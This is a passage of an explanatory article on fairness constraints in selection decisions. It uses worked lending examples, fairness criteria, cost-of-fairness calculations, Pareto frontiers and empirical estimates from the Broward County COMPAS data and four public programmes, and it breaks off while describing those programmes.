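# Fairness and utility in selection decisions: when fairness constraints and diversity goals are costly, and when they are not

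## What do fairness and utility mean in a selection decision?

Lenders, employers, universities, courts and public agencies all select people, usually by a score or by somebody's judgement of who is likely to succeed. Research on fairness in selection studies what happens when the chooser must also treat groups alike by some measure, for instance by lending to men and women at the same rate. The subject grew up around educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in that period proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they could not all hold at once. Interest revived in 2016 with a dispute over a risk score used in American courts. Computer scientists have since treated much of the subject as an optimisation problem of getting the best result for the institution while following a rule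 about groups.

### A bank with two hundred applicants

Suppose 200 people apply to a bank for identical loans, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Each applicant has either a high or a low credit score. Group A has 30 high scorers and group B has 60. In both groups, 90% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers repay. The bank gains 1 unit, roughly its interest, when a borrower repays, and loses 4 units, including much of the principal, when a borrower defaults. The numbers are invented, but the set-up is a simplified version of the one in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018).

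The bank needs a selection policy, a rule that gives each applicant a probability of getting a loan. In practice this is nearly always a cut-off score, and only applicants above it get loans. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get loans.

What does the bank expect to earn from one loan? If the applicant repays with probability p, the answer is

1 × p − 4 × (1 − p) = 5p − 4.

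Lending breaks even on average when the probability of repayment, p, is 0.8, and makes money only above that. For any gain G and loss L, the break-even point is L / (G + L), so it depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If that ratio were 10 instead of 4, the break-even point would be about 0.91.

The selector's utility is the sum of these expected gains and losses over everyone selected:

utility = Σ (applicants at each score) × (probability of selection at that score) × (5p − 4),

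added up over all scores and both groups. A high scorer is worth 0.5 to the bank and a low scorer −1.5. So a bank with no other concerns lends to all 90 high scorers, refuses the rest, and expects to make 45.

Real lenders' numbers are not far from these. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked with American credit scores from 2003 and took as their benchmark a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. About 82% of people at that score did not default on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. A lender that breaks even there must be losing about 4.6 times as much on a bad customer as it gains on a good one. (The chance of default on any one new loan was much lower, around 2%. The 82% figure concerns all of a person's accounts together.)

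Under this definition, utility can be something other than money. Liu and colleagues suggest that a college might count alumni donations or its rating as utility, and an advertiser might count its click-through rate.

### Three ways to compare the groups

The bank's policy ignores group membership altogether, yet it produces these figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay if given a loan | 62 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
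| Selection rate | 30% | 60% |
| Selected, among those who would repay | 27 of 62 (44%) | 54 of 74 (73%) |
| Selected, among those who would default | 3 of 38 (8%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| Repaid, among those selected | 90% | 90% |

Group A is the disadvantaged group here, meaning the group with the lower selection rate when the selector only maximises utility. Three of the rows each correspond to a fairness criterion.

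- Demographic parity (also called statistical parity) requires equal selection rates: P(selected | A) = P(selected | B). The bank fails it, 30% against 60%.
- Equal opportunity requires that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in each group: P(selected | would repay, A) = P(selected | would repay, B). The bank fails this too. This probability is the true positive rate.
- Predictive equality requires the same chance of selection among people who would fail: P(selected | would default, A) = P(selected | would default, B). This is the false positive rate, and here as well the groups differ.

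A policy that meets both equal opportunity and predictive equality satisfies what Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds.

Each criterion rests on a different idea of fairness. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could satisfy demographic parity by lending to carefully chosen people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. They also point out that if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity would forbid a bank with a perfect predictor from lending to exactly the people who will repay. Equal opportunity always allows this. But equal opportunity takes the outcome as given. If group A repays less often because of earlier injustice, equal opportunity does nothing about that, whereas demographic parity at least equalizes selection rates. Equal opportunity is also harder to check, because the bank never learns whether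 refused applicants would have repaid and has to estimate it.

A false positive means different things in different settings. In lending, it is a loan to someone who defaults, which is bad for the bank and perhaps for the borrower. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) studies judges deciding whom to detain before trial. There, "selected" means detained, and a false positive is a detained person who would not have committed a violent crime if released. Predictive equality is a natural demand in that case because it protects the people whom the error hurts. In lending, equal opportunity serves that purpose.

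All three criteria compare how groups are treated, so a bank that refused every applicant would satisfy them. A person can also complain of not getting what they are due, regardless of how others are treated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry notes that American constitutional law handles comparative complaints mainly through the equal protection clause and non-comparative ones through due process, and that some scholars would reserve the word "fairness" for comparisons.

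### Calibration, and the conflict between the criteria

The remaining property, calibration within groups, concerns the score. A score is calibrated within groups if it matches the success rate in each group. Among people with a score of 0.9, for example, 90% succeed in group A and 90% succeed in group B. The bank's score is calibrated by construction. Calibration matters because a selector would otherwise have an incentive to treat equal scores unequally, for example if a score of 0.9 corresponded to a 95% success rate in one group and 85% in the other.

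The 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, was about calibration and equal error rates. In Broward County, Florida, the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, and other critics replied that the score predicted equally well for both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found, for example, that among defendants scoring seven out of ten, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

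Both sides were right about the data, and two results from that autumn explain how. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who have the predicted outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. They proved that a score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of members with the outcome. A score that nearly meets all three must come close to one of those two cases. The bank's groups have base rates of 62% and 74%, and its calibrated score fails the other two conditions, because applicants who would repay average 0.67 in group A and 0.79 in group B, while those who would default average 0.53 and 0.59.

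Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar conclusion through one line of algebra. Write b for a group's base rate and v for the share of selected people who turn out to have the outcome. Then

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × true positive rate.

If the predictive value v is the same in both groups but the base rate b differs, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and the tool had rated 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white reoffenders as low risk.

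The two theorems are slightly different, and people often confuse them. Equal v at one cut-off is called predictive parity, while calibration is a condition on every score. The 2016 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* treated predictive parity as a consequence of calibration. Chouldechova (2017) separated them in the revision, because a calibrated score can fail predictive parity. Suppose the bank's high scorers were a mix of people at 0.85 and 0.95. If group A's were mostly at 0.85 and group B's mostly at 0.95, the score would still be calibrated, but group B's high scorers would repay their loans more often. The exact algebraic conflict is between predictive parity and equal error rates, while Kleinberg and colleagues showed that calibration conflicts with equal average scores.

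Later work by Matsui Smola and Smola shows that when base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions: the groups have the same distribution of scores, people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in each group, and each score means the same thing in every group. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, work out how much unfairness must remain. For a yes-or-no outcome and a score calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of the miscalibration between groups and the gaps in average score equals the score's mean squared error times the difference between a group's share of the successes and its share of the failures. In the bank example, group A makes up 46% of the people who would repay and 59% of those who would default. Halving the mean squared error would halve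 the weighted sum. A better score therefore eases the conflict, although the terms in the sum are signed, so a gap against group A can cancel one in its favour.

Calibration alone is weak protection against unfair decisions. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If the groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the score is calibrated, but the bank can still use it to refuse creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

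### Costly to whom?

Imposing a fairness criterion generally changes whom the bank selects, and so changes its profit. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues write that "fairness has a cost", they mean a loss in the selector's utility. They proved that the best policy under demographic parity or predictive equality still uses cut-offs, but a different one for each group, so it cannot give the selector more utility than the policy it would have chosen without the constraint.

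Selection decisions also bring gains and losses to applicants. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues assume that a borrower's credit score rises 75 points on repayment and falls 150 on default. A borrower then breaks even at a repayment probability of two thirds, well below the bank's 0.8. Someone at 0.7 would gain 7.5 points on average from a loan on which the bank expects to lose 0.5 units, so a refusal that is right for the bank is a loss to the applicant. At 0.5 the loan is bad for both, and the borrower expects to lose 37.5 points, so selecting more people from a group does not always help the group. In the example, refusal also harms the 35 people in group A and 20 in group B who would have repaid. Liu and colleagues assume that refusal has no average effect on a person's score, and in such a model these losses appear only as a widening gap between the groups.

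Selection decisions also affect society as a third party. A court's utility is supposed to be the same as society's. Corbett-Davies and colleagues define it as violent crimes prevented minus a constant times the number of people detained, where the constant is the cost of one detention in units of crime. They call this *immediate* utility because it leaves out long-term and systemic effects, which may be large. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that different lending standards for different groups could improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, which a bank's profit would not reflect. A constraint that reduces a bank's profit may therefore benefit society, or it may harm society by much more than the bank's loss if it leads to defaults that others have to absorb.

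### Constraints, diversity and the number of places

A fairness constraint limits which policies the selector can use without changing the selector's goal. The bank still seeks profit, but only among policies that meet the criterion. A diversity objective changes the goal, because it places value on the make-up of the selected set. Utility can then no longer be a sum of separate individual values, as the bank's was, because what one person adds depends on who else is selected. Suppose a selector wants a spread of ages and has two places for three candidates aged 30, 31 and 60. The 31-year-old adds a lot to the spread if the other person selected is 60, and almost nothing if the other is 30.

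A selection can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. In an example from *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* (2020), the set of four Nobel laureates with the greatest diversity of age at the time of the award contains only men. *Fair Diversity Maximization via Local Search* (2026) notes that a standard objective, which picks the set whose two most similar members are as far apart as possible, can leave out an entire group. Conversely, the bank could meet demographic parity exactly with borrowers who all do the same job in the same town.

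It also matters whether the number of places is fixed, as at a university with 500 beds, or open, as at a bank with ample funds. Without a fairness constraint, the difference matters little. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that, for a smoothly distributed score, maximising utility with a given cost per person selected is equivalent to filling some fixed number of places as well as possible. The same holds under each constraint they study, but the matching number can change with the constraint. A selector with an open number can therefore respond to a fairness rule by selecting more or fewer people, which a selector with fixed places cannot do.

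In the loan example, if the bank has exactly 90 loans to give, demographic parity means 45 for each group, and every loan that group A gains is one that group B loses. If the number of loans is not fixed, the bank can choose any lending rate, as long as it is the same for both groups. Lending to 60 people in each group would leave it with no profit, because the extra borrowers in group A are all low scorers. Lending to 30 in each earns it 30 units, the most it can make under the rule. The bank therefore maximises its profit under parity by turning away 30 good borrowers from group B, and nobody in group A gains a loan.

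## Why does a fairness constraint cost the selector anything, and how is the cost calculated?

In the loan example, demographic parity cut the bank's profit from 45 units to 30. The most profitable policy uses one cut-off for everybody, which gave the two groups different selection rates. Equalising the rates meant moving a cut-off to a less profitable level. Most of the theory on the cost of fairness makes this argument precise.

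### One cut-off for everybody, or one for each group

Write p for a person's probability of success given everything the selector knows, c for the break-even point, and d for the probability that the policy selects that person. Apart from a constant factor, the selector's utility per applicant is the average of

d × (p − c).

The bank's formula has this form, since 5p − 4 = 5 × (p − 0.8), and so does the formula for judges described earlier. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that p varies smoothly over the whole range from 0 to 1, with no lumps and no gaps, and prove that the best policies are these:

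- With no constraint, select everyone with p ≥ c, whatever their group.
- Under demographic parity, select everyone in group g with p ≥ t(g), where the cut-off t(g) can differ between groups.
- Under predictive equality, do the same with other values of t(g).

They prove a similar result for a rule requiring equal selection rates across groups among people who share an approved characteristic, such as the same number of prior convictions. The cut-off then depends on that characteristic as well as on the group.

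The unconstrained case follows from the meaning of the break-even point. Under demographic parity, a selector that accepts 40% of each group does best to take the most promising 40%, which means setting a cut-off for each group. The selector then only has to choose the rate. Because each further person is less promising than the last, utility rises to a single peak and then falls as the rate increases.

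Under predictive equality, the best policy uses a cut-off in each group. If a policy has equal false positive rates but does not use cut-offs, then in at least one group it selects some people with a low p while passing over others with a higher p. Suppose it selects 10 people at 0.5 and passes over 20 at 0.75. Replacing the 10 with the 20 keeps expected failures among those selected at 5, so the false positive rate does not change, but it raises expected successes from 5 to 15. The selector can improve any policy without cut-offs in this way. A similar exchange works for equal opportunity. Replacing three people at 0.5 with two at 0.75 keeps expected successes at 1.5 and removes one expected failure.

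The best unconstrained policy is unique, so a selector does worse under any other policy. A fairness criterion therefore causes no loss only if the best policy, a single cut-off, already satisfies it, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues think unlikely in practice. Equal base rates would not guarantee that it does. In their simulation of two populations with the same average risk, a single cut-off still detained more of the population with more high-risk people and gave it a higher false positive rate.

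### A worked example with 500 applicants

Suppose the same bank, which gains 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, has a more varied set of applicants. Group A is again the disadvantaged group.

| Probability of repaying | Expected gain per loan | Group A, per 100 people | Group B, per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 20 | 10 |
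| 0.5 | −1.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.3 | −2.5 | 30 | 10 |

With 100 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, the unconstrained bank lends to everyone at 0.85 or above. That is 30 people in group A, worth 12.5 units, and 280 in group B, worth 150, for a total of 162.5.

Under demographic parity, the bank has to find the most profitable common lending rate. Each extra percentage point means one more loan in group A and four more in group B. Between 40% and 50%, the next person in group A has a 0.75 chance of repaying and loses the bank 0.25 on average, while the next four in group B each have a 0.85 chance and together earn it 1, so raising the rate increases profit. Beyond 50%, the next person in group A has a 0.5 chance and loses the bank 1.5, while the next four in group B still earn it 1. The bank therefore stops at 50% and makes 137.5. This is 25 less than it would make without the constraint,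 because it loses 5 on 20 unprofitable loans in group A and forgoes 20 by refusing 80 profitable borrowers in group B.

(At 50%, the bank lends to only a third of group B's applicants at 0.85, who all look the same to it. It would have to draw lots among them, which is why a selection policy has to allow for probabilities.)

In a smooth population the stopping rule has a neat form. Write gA and gB for the groups' shares of the applicants, and tA and tB for their cut-offs. Raising the common rate slightly adds people at tA and tB in proportion to gA and gB, and the selector stops when together they are worth nothing:

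gA × (tA − c) + gB × (tB − c) = 0, so gA × tA + gB × tB = c.

The two cut-offs, weighted by each group's share of applicants, average to the break-even point, so the smaller group's cut-off moves further from it. For example, if the break-even point is 0.80, group A supplies a tenth of the applicants and group B's cut-off is 0.82, then group A's must be 0.62.

Equal opportunity requires the bank to lend at the same rate in both groups among people who would repay, who number 60.5 in group A and 316 in group B. The bank does best to lend to everyone in group A whose probability of repaying is 0.75 or above, which reaches 41.5 of the 60.5, or 68.6%. It matches that rate in group B by lending to all 160 people at 0.95 and about 76 of the 120 at 0.85. Under predictive equality, the bank instead keeps every loan in group B and extends lending in group A until 31% of each group's would-be defaulters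 get loans.

| Policy | Loans to group A | Loans to group B | Bank's utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 30 | 280 | 162.5 | – |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 200 | 137.5 | 15.4% |
| Equal opportunity | 50 | 236 | 146.6 | 9.8% |
| Predictive equality | 57 | 280 | 146.3 | 10.0% |

Equal opportunity and predictive equality cost the bank nearly the same amount, but the costs come from different borrowers. Under equal opportunity, the bank refuses 44 good borrowers in group B, while under predictive equality it refuses none but makes 27 losing loans in group A.

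### The price of fairness

The last column is the price of fairness, the share of the best attainable utility that the selector loses by obeying the constraint:

(utility without the constraint − best utility with it) / utility without the constraint.

The cost depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on how they differ. If the percentages in the first table stay the same and only the sizes change, demographic parity reduces profit by 20% when the groups are equal, by 15.4% with 100 applicants in group A and 400 in group B, and by 10% with 100 and 900. In the last case the bank responds differently. The profit from group B's good borrowers is too large to give up, so the bank keeps lending to 70% of group B and raises group A's rate to 70% as well. It makes 20 extra loans with a 0.75 chance of repayment and 20 with a 0.5 chance, expects 15 of them to default, and loses 35 units of its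 350 profit. Once group B is more than six times the size of group A, the loss stays at 35 units as group B grows, so the percentage loss falls towards zero.

The price can be as high as 100%. If everyone in group A had a 0.3 chance of repaying and everyone in an equally large group B had a 0.95 chance, the bank would satisfy demographic parity by lending to nobody. Worst-case results, which come up again in the discussion of repeated selection, concern populations like this one.

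The size of the loss also depends on what counts as utility. Suppose that the bank with 500 applicants must make 310 loans, the number it would choose without a constraint. Demographic parity then means 62 loans to group A and 248 to group B. Profit falls by 19%, to 131.5, compared with a fall of 15.4% when the bank could make fewer loans. The same change in policy reduces the number of loans repaid by 2%, from 280.5 to 274.3, and increases the number of defaults by 21%, from 29.5 to 35.7. Profit is a small difference between large gains and large losses, so a small change in who repays has a large effect on it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that demographic parity would raise violent crime by released defendants in Broward County by 9%. Like the 21% rise in defaults, this is a change in bad outcomes, and the percentage would look different as a share of everything the court achieves.

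### Why small shifts are nearly free

When the number of places is fixed, the selector's utility depends only on how many of the people selected succeed. Each success replaced by a failure lowers utility by G + L, because the selector forgoes the gain G from a success and incurs the loss L from a failure.

Start from the single cut-off and move a small number of places from group B to group A, amounting to a share d of all applicants. The new people in group A come from just below the cut-off. Let fA be the density of group A's success probabilities there, so that a narrow band of width h holds a share fA × h of the group and gA × fA × h of all applicants. To find d people, the selector has to go down a distance of

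h = d / (gA × fA).

On average the new people are half that distance below the cut-off. By the same reasoning, the people who lose their places in group B are on average d / (2 × gB × fB) above it. Multiplying the difference by the number of people moved gives the loss of successes per applicant:

(d² / 2) × (1/(gA × fA) + 1/(gB × fB)).

Multiplied by G + L, this is the loss of utility.

The expected number of successes lost grows with the square of the number of places moved from one group to the other, because the first applicants swapped have almost the same chance of success and each later pair differs more. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, half from each group, and the density of success probabilities near the cut-off is 1 in both groups, so each percentage point holds 1% of a group, or 5 applicants. Moving 25 places then loses 1.25 expected successes, and moving 100 places loses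 20, which is 16 times as many.

To close a gap in selection rates, the selector must move a share d = gA × gB × gap. If the density f is the same in both groups, the loss is gA × gB × gap² / (2f). In the example, moving 25 places closes a gap of 10 percentage points, and moving 100 closes a gap of 40. The second figure is rougher because it depends on the density staying the same over a wide range.

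The approximation fails when few people are near the cut-off. In the 500-applicant example, nobody is between 0.75 and 0.85, so moving even the first loan from group B to group A costs the bank half a unit. A selector could expect small changes to be free if it had many nearly identical applicants around its cut-off.

If the number of places is not fixed, small shifts in the cut-off also reduce utility only slightly, because the selector neither gains nor loses by selecting the person at the cut-off.

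### Partial fairness and the Pareto frontier

A selector can also narrow a gap without closing it. For the bank with 500 applicants, these are the least costly ways to reach each demographic parity gap.

| Gap in selection rates | Group A | Group B | Bank's utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 30% | 70% | 162.5 | – |
| 20 points | 50% | 70% | 157.5 | 3.1% |
| 10 points | 50% | 60% | 147.5 | 9.2% |
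| 0 points | 50% | 50% | 137.5 | 15.4% |

Halving the gap costs about a fifth as much as closing it. The bank first makes slightly unprofitable loans in group A, losing 0.25 units for each point by which the gap shrinks. The next people in group A have a 0.5 chance of repaying, and lending to them would lose more than refusing good borrowers in group B, which costs 1 unit per point.

Policies like these make up the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that the selector cannot improve on one goal without doing worse on the other. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had noted that cut-offs remain best when false positive rates only have to be within some margin of each other. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extended the result to the whole frontier and to a much wider class of fairness measures.

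One way to measure fairness is to assign each applicant a benefit or harm that depends on whether the person is selected and whether the person succeeds. If the benefit is 1 for anyone selected and 0 for everyone else, a group's average benefit is its selection rate. A different assignment could count a loan that ends in default as a harm. The fairness measure is then any single score that depends on the groups' average benefits, such as the difference between them or the average of the worse-off group, which follows John Rawls's theory of justice. The averages can also cover only part of each group. Equal opportunity, for example, uses only those who would succeed.

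Wilms and Heitz prove that every policy on the frontier applies a definite cut-off on success probability in each group. The proof again uses exchanges. If a group's rule is not a cut-off, the selector can always shift selection between two levels of p in a way that raises utility and keeps the group's average benefit the same. The fairness score does not change, because it depends only on the group averages. To trace the frontier, the selector can try every pair of cut-offs on a fine grid and keep the pairs that no other pair beats. Wilms and Heitz tried four million rules in one example. The search requires only the distribution of success probabilities in each group, which is easier to estimate than each person's probability.

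The theorem handles only one fairness score at a time, so it does not cover equalized odds. It also assumes that group members with the same outcome get the same benefit.

How much the selector loses depends heavily on how fairness is measured. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) compared two fairness measures on a German credit dataset, allowing a different cut-off for each group. Policies that served the worse-off group well kept about 98% of the lender's maximum utility, while removing all difference between the groups' average benefits left the lender with less than 75%.

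Gupta and colleagues also found that partly random policies could extend the frontier, mainly when the score was the difference between the groups. This need not contradict the theorem, because their comparison included only cut-off rules that select people above the cut-off. Wilms and Heitz show that the best rule sometimes selects people below a cut-off instead.

### When the best rule rejects the most promising

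An upper cut-off selects people with a low probability of success and refuses those with a high one. For fairness measures based on average benefit over a whole group, Wilms and Heitz find that an upper cut-off can be optimal only if an applicant's expected benefit from selection changes sign at some probability of success between 0 and 1. If selection is good for everybody, or counts as good for everybody, as it does under demographic parity, the best rule is an ordinary cut-off.

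One constructed example could describe a medical treatment with severe side effects. The selector gains 1 by treating someone who has the disease and loses 0.5 by treating someone who does not, so it breaks even when the probability of disease is one third. The patient gains 1 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so treatment is good for the patient only when that probability is above one half. Members of group 1 are more likely to have the disease, 62.5% on average against 45% in group 0, and they benefit more when both groups have the same cut-off of one third. The fairness score is the gap between the groups' average benefits.

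To narrow this gap, the selector can raise group 0's cut-off, which spares some patients a harmful treatment. It can also reduce the benefit to group 1. If it refuses a group 1 patient whose probability of illness is 0.9, it removes 0.8 units of benefit and loses 0.85. To remove the same benefit by refusing patients at 0.6, it must refuse four of them and loses 1.6. The selector therefore loses less by refusing the patients who would gain most. On the frontier, it first lowers group 1's cut-off until it treats everyone in that group, including people whom the treatment harms on average. At a gap of 0.18 it has reached that point, and group 0's cut-off is 0.42. To narrow the gap further, it begins to refuse the group 1 patients who are most likely to be ill.

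This hardly seems fair to anybody. The problem is that the score improves whenever the better-off group loses. A score based only on the worse-off group would give the selector no reason to do it. The selector in this example is also more lenient than its patients' interests warrant. The bank is stricter than its borrowers' interests warrant, since it breaks even at 0.8 and they break even at two thirds in the simulation described earlier. Wilms and Heitz prove that a selector that is stricter in this way uses ordinary cut-offs, as long as each group gains on average from the loans.

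Predictive parity, which requires the same success rate among the people selected in each group, can produce upper cut-offs for another reason. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, consider a selector that must reach a target success rate in every group. The target fixes the average value of each person selected, so if the target rate is profitable, the selector wants to select as many people as possible. If the target is above a group's base rate, the selector starts with the people most likely to succeed and works down until the average falls to the target. If the target is below the base rate, selecting everybody gives too high an average, so the selector starts with the people least likely to succeed and leaves out those at the top.

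In one simulation, a lender gains 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default. The disadvantaged group has 20,000 people and a base rate of 39%, and the other group has 2,000 people and a base rate of 60%. With the same cut-off for both groups, 51% of borrowers in the disadvantaged group repay, compared with 63% in the other. Predictive parity requires these rates to be equal, and the most profitable common rate is 56%. To reach it, the lender accepts everyone in the small group with a repayment probability up to 0.84 and refuses those above, its best customers in that group, to avoid raising the large group's cut-off further. When the groups are equal in size, the lender accepts applicants above a cut-off in both groups, but the cut-off is 0.44 for the disadvantaged group and 0.08 for the other. Predictive parity can therefore hold the disadvantaged group to a higher standard.

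### What the selector is able to know

The analysis so far takes the information about applicants as given. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Design*, study how the frontier changes with the inputs an algorithm can use. They measure accuracy by the average loss from wrong decisions in each group, and fairness by the difference between the two groups' losses. One algorithm is better than another if it is no worse on any of these three measures and better on at least one.

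The shape of the frontier depends on whether the inputs are skewed towards one group. They are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both groups' best algorithms, and balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best algorithm. Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in an earlier version of the paper, suggest how balance might arise. Frequent changes of address could be a good sign among high-income borrowers, who move for new opportunities, and a bad sign among low-income borrowers, who move because of evictions, so a rule that uses this signal correctly for one group would misjudge the other.

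With balanced inputs, one group's error falls along the frontier as the other's rises, and nobody who values accuracy and fairness should accept higher errors for both groups. With skewed inputs, the frontier also has a stretch where the gap between the groups' errors shrinks only because both errors rise. A policy that harms both groups can then be the best choice for someone who cares enough about equality.

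The earlier version contains a small example in which a high-or-low score is right for 75% of a Red group and 67% of a Blue group. The best algorithm for both groups follows the score, with errors of 25% and 33%, so the inputs are skewed towards Red. If the algorithm cannot see group membership, following the score less often narrows the gap by raising Red's error faster than Blue's, but the errors become equal only when the algorithm ignores the score entirely and is wrong half the time for everybody. If it can see who is Red, it can follow the score for every Blue applicant and toss a coin for a third of the Red ones, which makes both errors 33%. Red is still worse off and Blue is no better off than under the best algorithm, but accuracy falls much less than when the algorithm cannot see group membership.

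Liang and colleagues show that the same pattern holds generally. When the inputs reveal group membership, the group with the higher error has its lowest possible error at every point on the frontier. Access to group membership therefore always helps the group that was worse off without it.

A regulator often controls only an algorithm's inputs, while a firm that cares only about accuracy chooses the algorithm. Liang and colleagues find that banning group membership or another informative input is then a mistake whenever the inputs are not skewed, however the regulator weighs fairness against accuracy. The earlier version of their paper applies this analysis to test scores in college admissions. Excluding the scores makes every such regulator worse off if colleges may use group membership, but some regulators could be right to exclude them if colleges may not use it.

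Withholding group membership from an algorithm also does not guarantee that it will apply the same cut-off to every group. Wilms and Heitz tested a published fairness method on US census data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. The method had no access to the sensitive attribute. When it reduced the gap in selection rates to 5 points, it still lowered the effective cut-off for one group and raised it for the other, because other features were correlated with membership. It was also less accurate than the frontier allowed. Wilms and Heitz regard this as a single observation but expect it to generalise.

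A selector has to estimate its frontier from a limited sample, so an algorithm may look inefficient by chance. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) provides a statistical test for whether an existing algorithm lies on the frontier. The achievable pairs of group errors form a convex set, and how far the set extends in each direction describes it completely, so Liu and Molinari estimate those extents and their uncertainty. The test is useful in American discrimination law, where an employer can defend a hiring process that disadvantages a protected group as a business necessity, and the challenger can answer that another process would meet the same need with less disparity. If the employer's algorithm is off the frontier, some alternative is at least as accurate for both groups and no more unequal, and is strictly better in at least one of those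 respects.

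## How large has the cost been in real data?

The bank's customers were invented, so its losses of 10% or 15% don't show how much real selectors lose. Real losses depend on how people's chances of success are spread within each group, which researchers have to estimate from records. Two early attempts gave very different answers. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) estimated the 9% rise in violent crime mentioned earlier. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reported removing large disparities in four public programmes with almost no loss of accuracy.

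### Pretrial detention in Broward County

The Florida estimate uses ProPublica's records of 3,377 Black and white defendants. Each was either arrested for a violent crime within two years of the COMPAS assessment or spent two years out of custody without such an arrest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a model to predict these arrests from everything in the records except race. It ranked defendants by risk slightly better than COMPAS did, and adding race did not improve it.

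They fixed the detention rate at 30%, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. For each fairness rule, they looked for the cut-offs that would prevent the most violent crime. They did this on 100 random splits of the data, training on 70% of defendants and measuring results on the rest. A single cut-off would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no later violent arrest, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

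| Rule | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Low-risk people among those detained |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Predictive equality | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here means that the single cut-off would have released the person. Detaining 30% of the 3,377 defendants means about 1,013 detentions, so demographic parity would detain about 172 lower-risk people (about 5% of all defendants) in place of 172 higher-risk ones. The last row depends heavily on treating prior convictions as the only legitimate reason for a difference. If every variable counted as legitimate, the rule would not constrain the court.

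The main objection to these figures is that they count arrests, not crimes. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a Black defendant is more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour, and the model understates the risk white defendants pose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept this but argue that it matters less for violent crime, because the racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches victims' reports.

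Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested that reply in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using police records from 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. They kept only incidents with one victim and one offender, including about 100,000 robberies and more than 3 million assaults. Within a state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that a history of over-policing makes Black communities less willing to cooperate.

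Arrests for robbery and assault do not seem to exaggerate Black offending in these data, which is evidence against the simple version of the objection. But the data aren't enough to defend the reply either. Arrest rates varied a lot by place and type of crime, and the estimated effect of race changed direction depending on which crimes were included. Florida was not one of the 16 states, and the records omit unreported crimes. The true cost in Broward County could be higher or lower than 9%.

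A separate problem is the time span. Pretrial detention prevents crime only until the trial, while the outcome in the data covers two years.

### Four public programmes

Rodolfa and colleagues studied four models for programmes that offer help to a limited number of people, properties or projects. They developed three with government agencies and the fourth as an exercise on public data from DonorsChoose, a site where teachers ask for donations.

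| Programme | Places | Outcome to predict | Share with the outcome | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 | Jail booking within a year | 12% | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | 500 | Serious safety violation | 43% | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students, El Salvador | 10,000 | Dropping out | 25% | Students over the usual age for their grade, and others |
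| Help for classroom funding requests | 1,000 | Request not fully funded | 24% | Poorer and richer schools |

They defined fairness as equal recall, also called equal opportunity, and measured performance by precision, the share of those selected who turn out to have the outcome.

To imitate real use, the researchers trained many models on past data. They used a later period to choose the models and to find group cut-offs that equalised recall without changing the number of places, then applied those cut-offs to an even later period.

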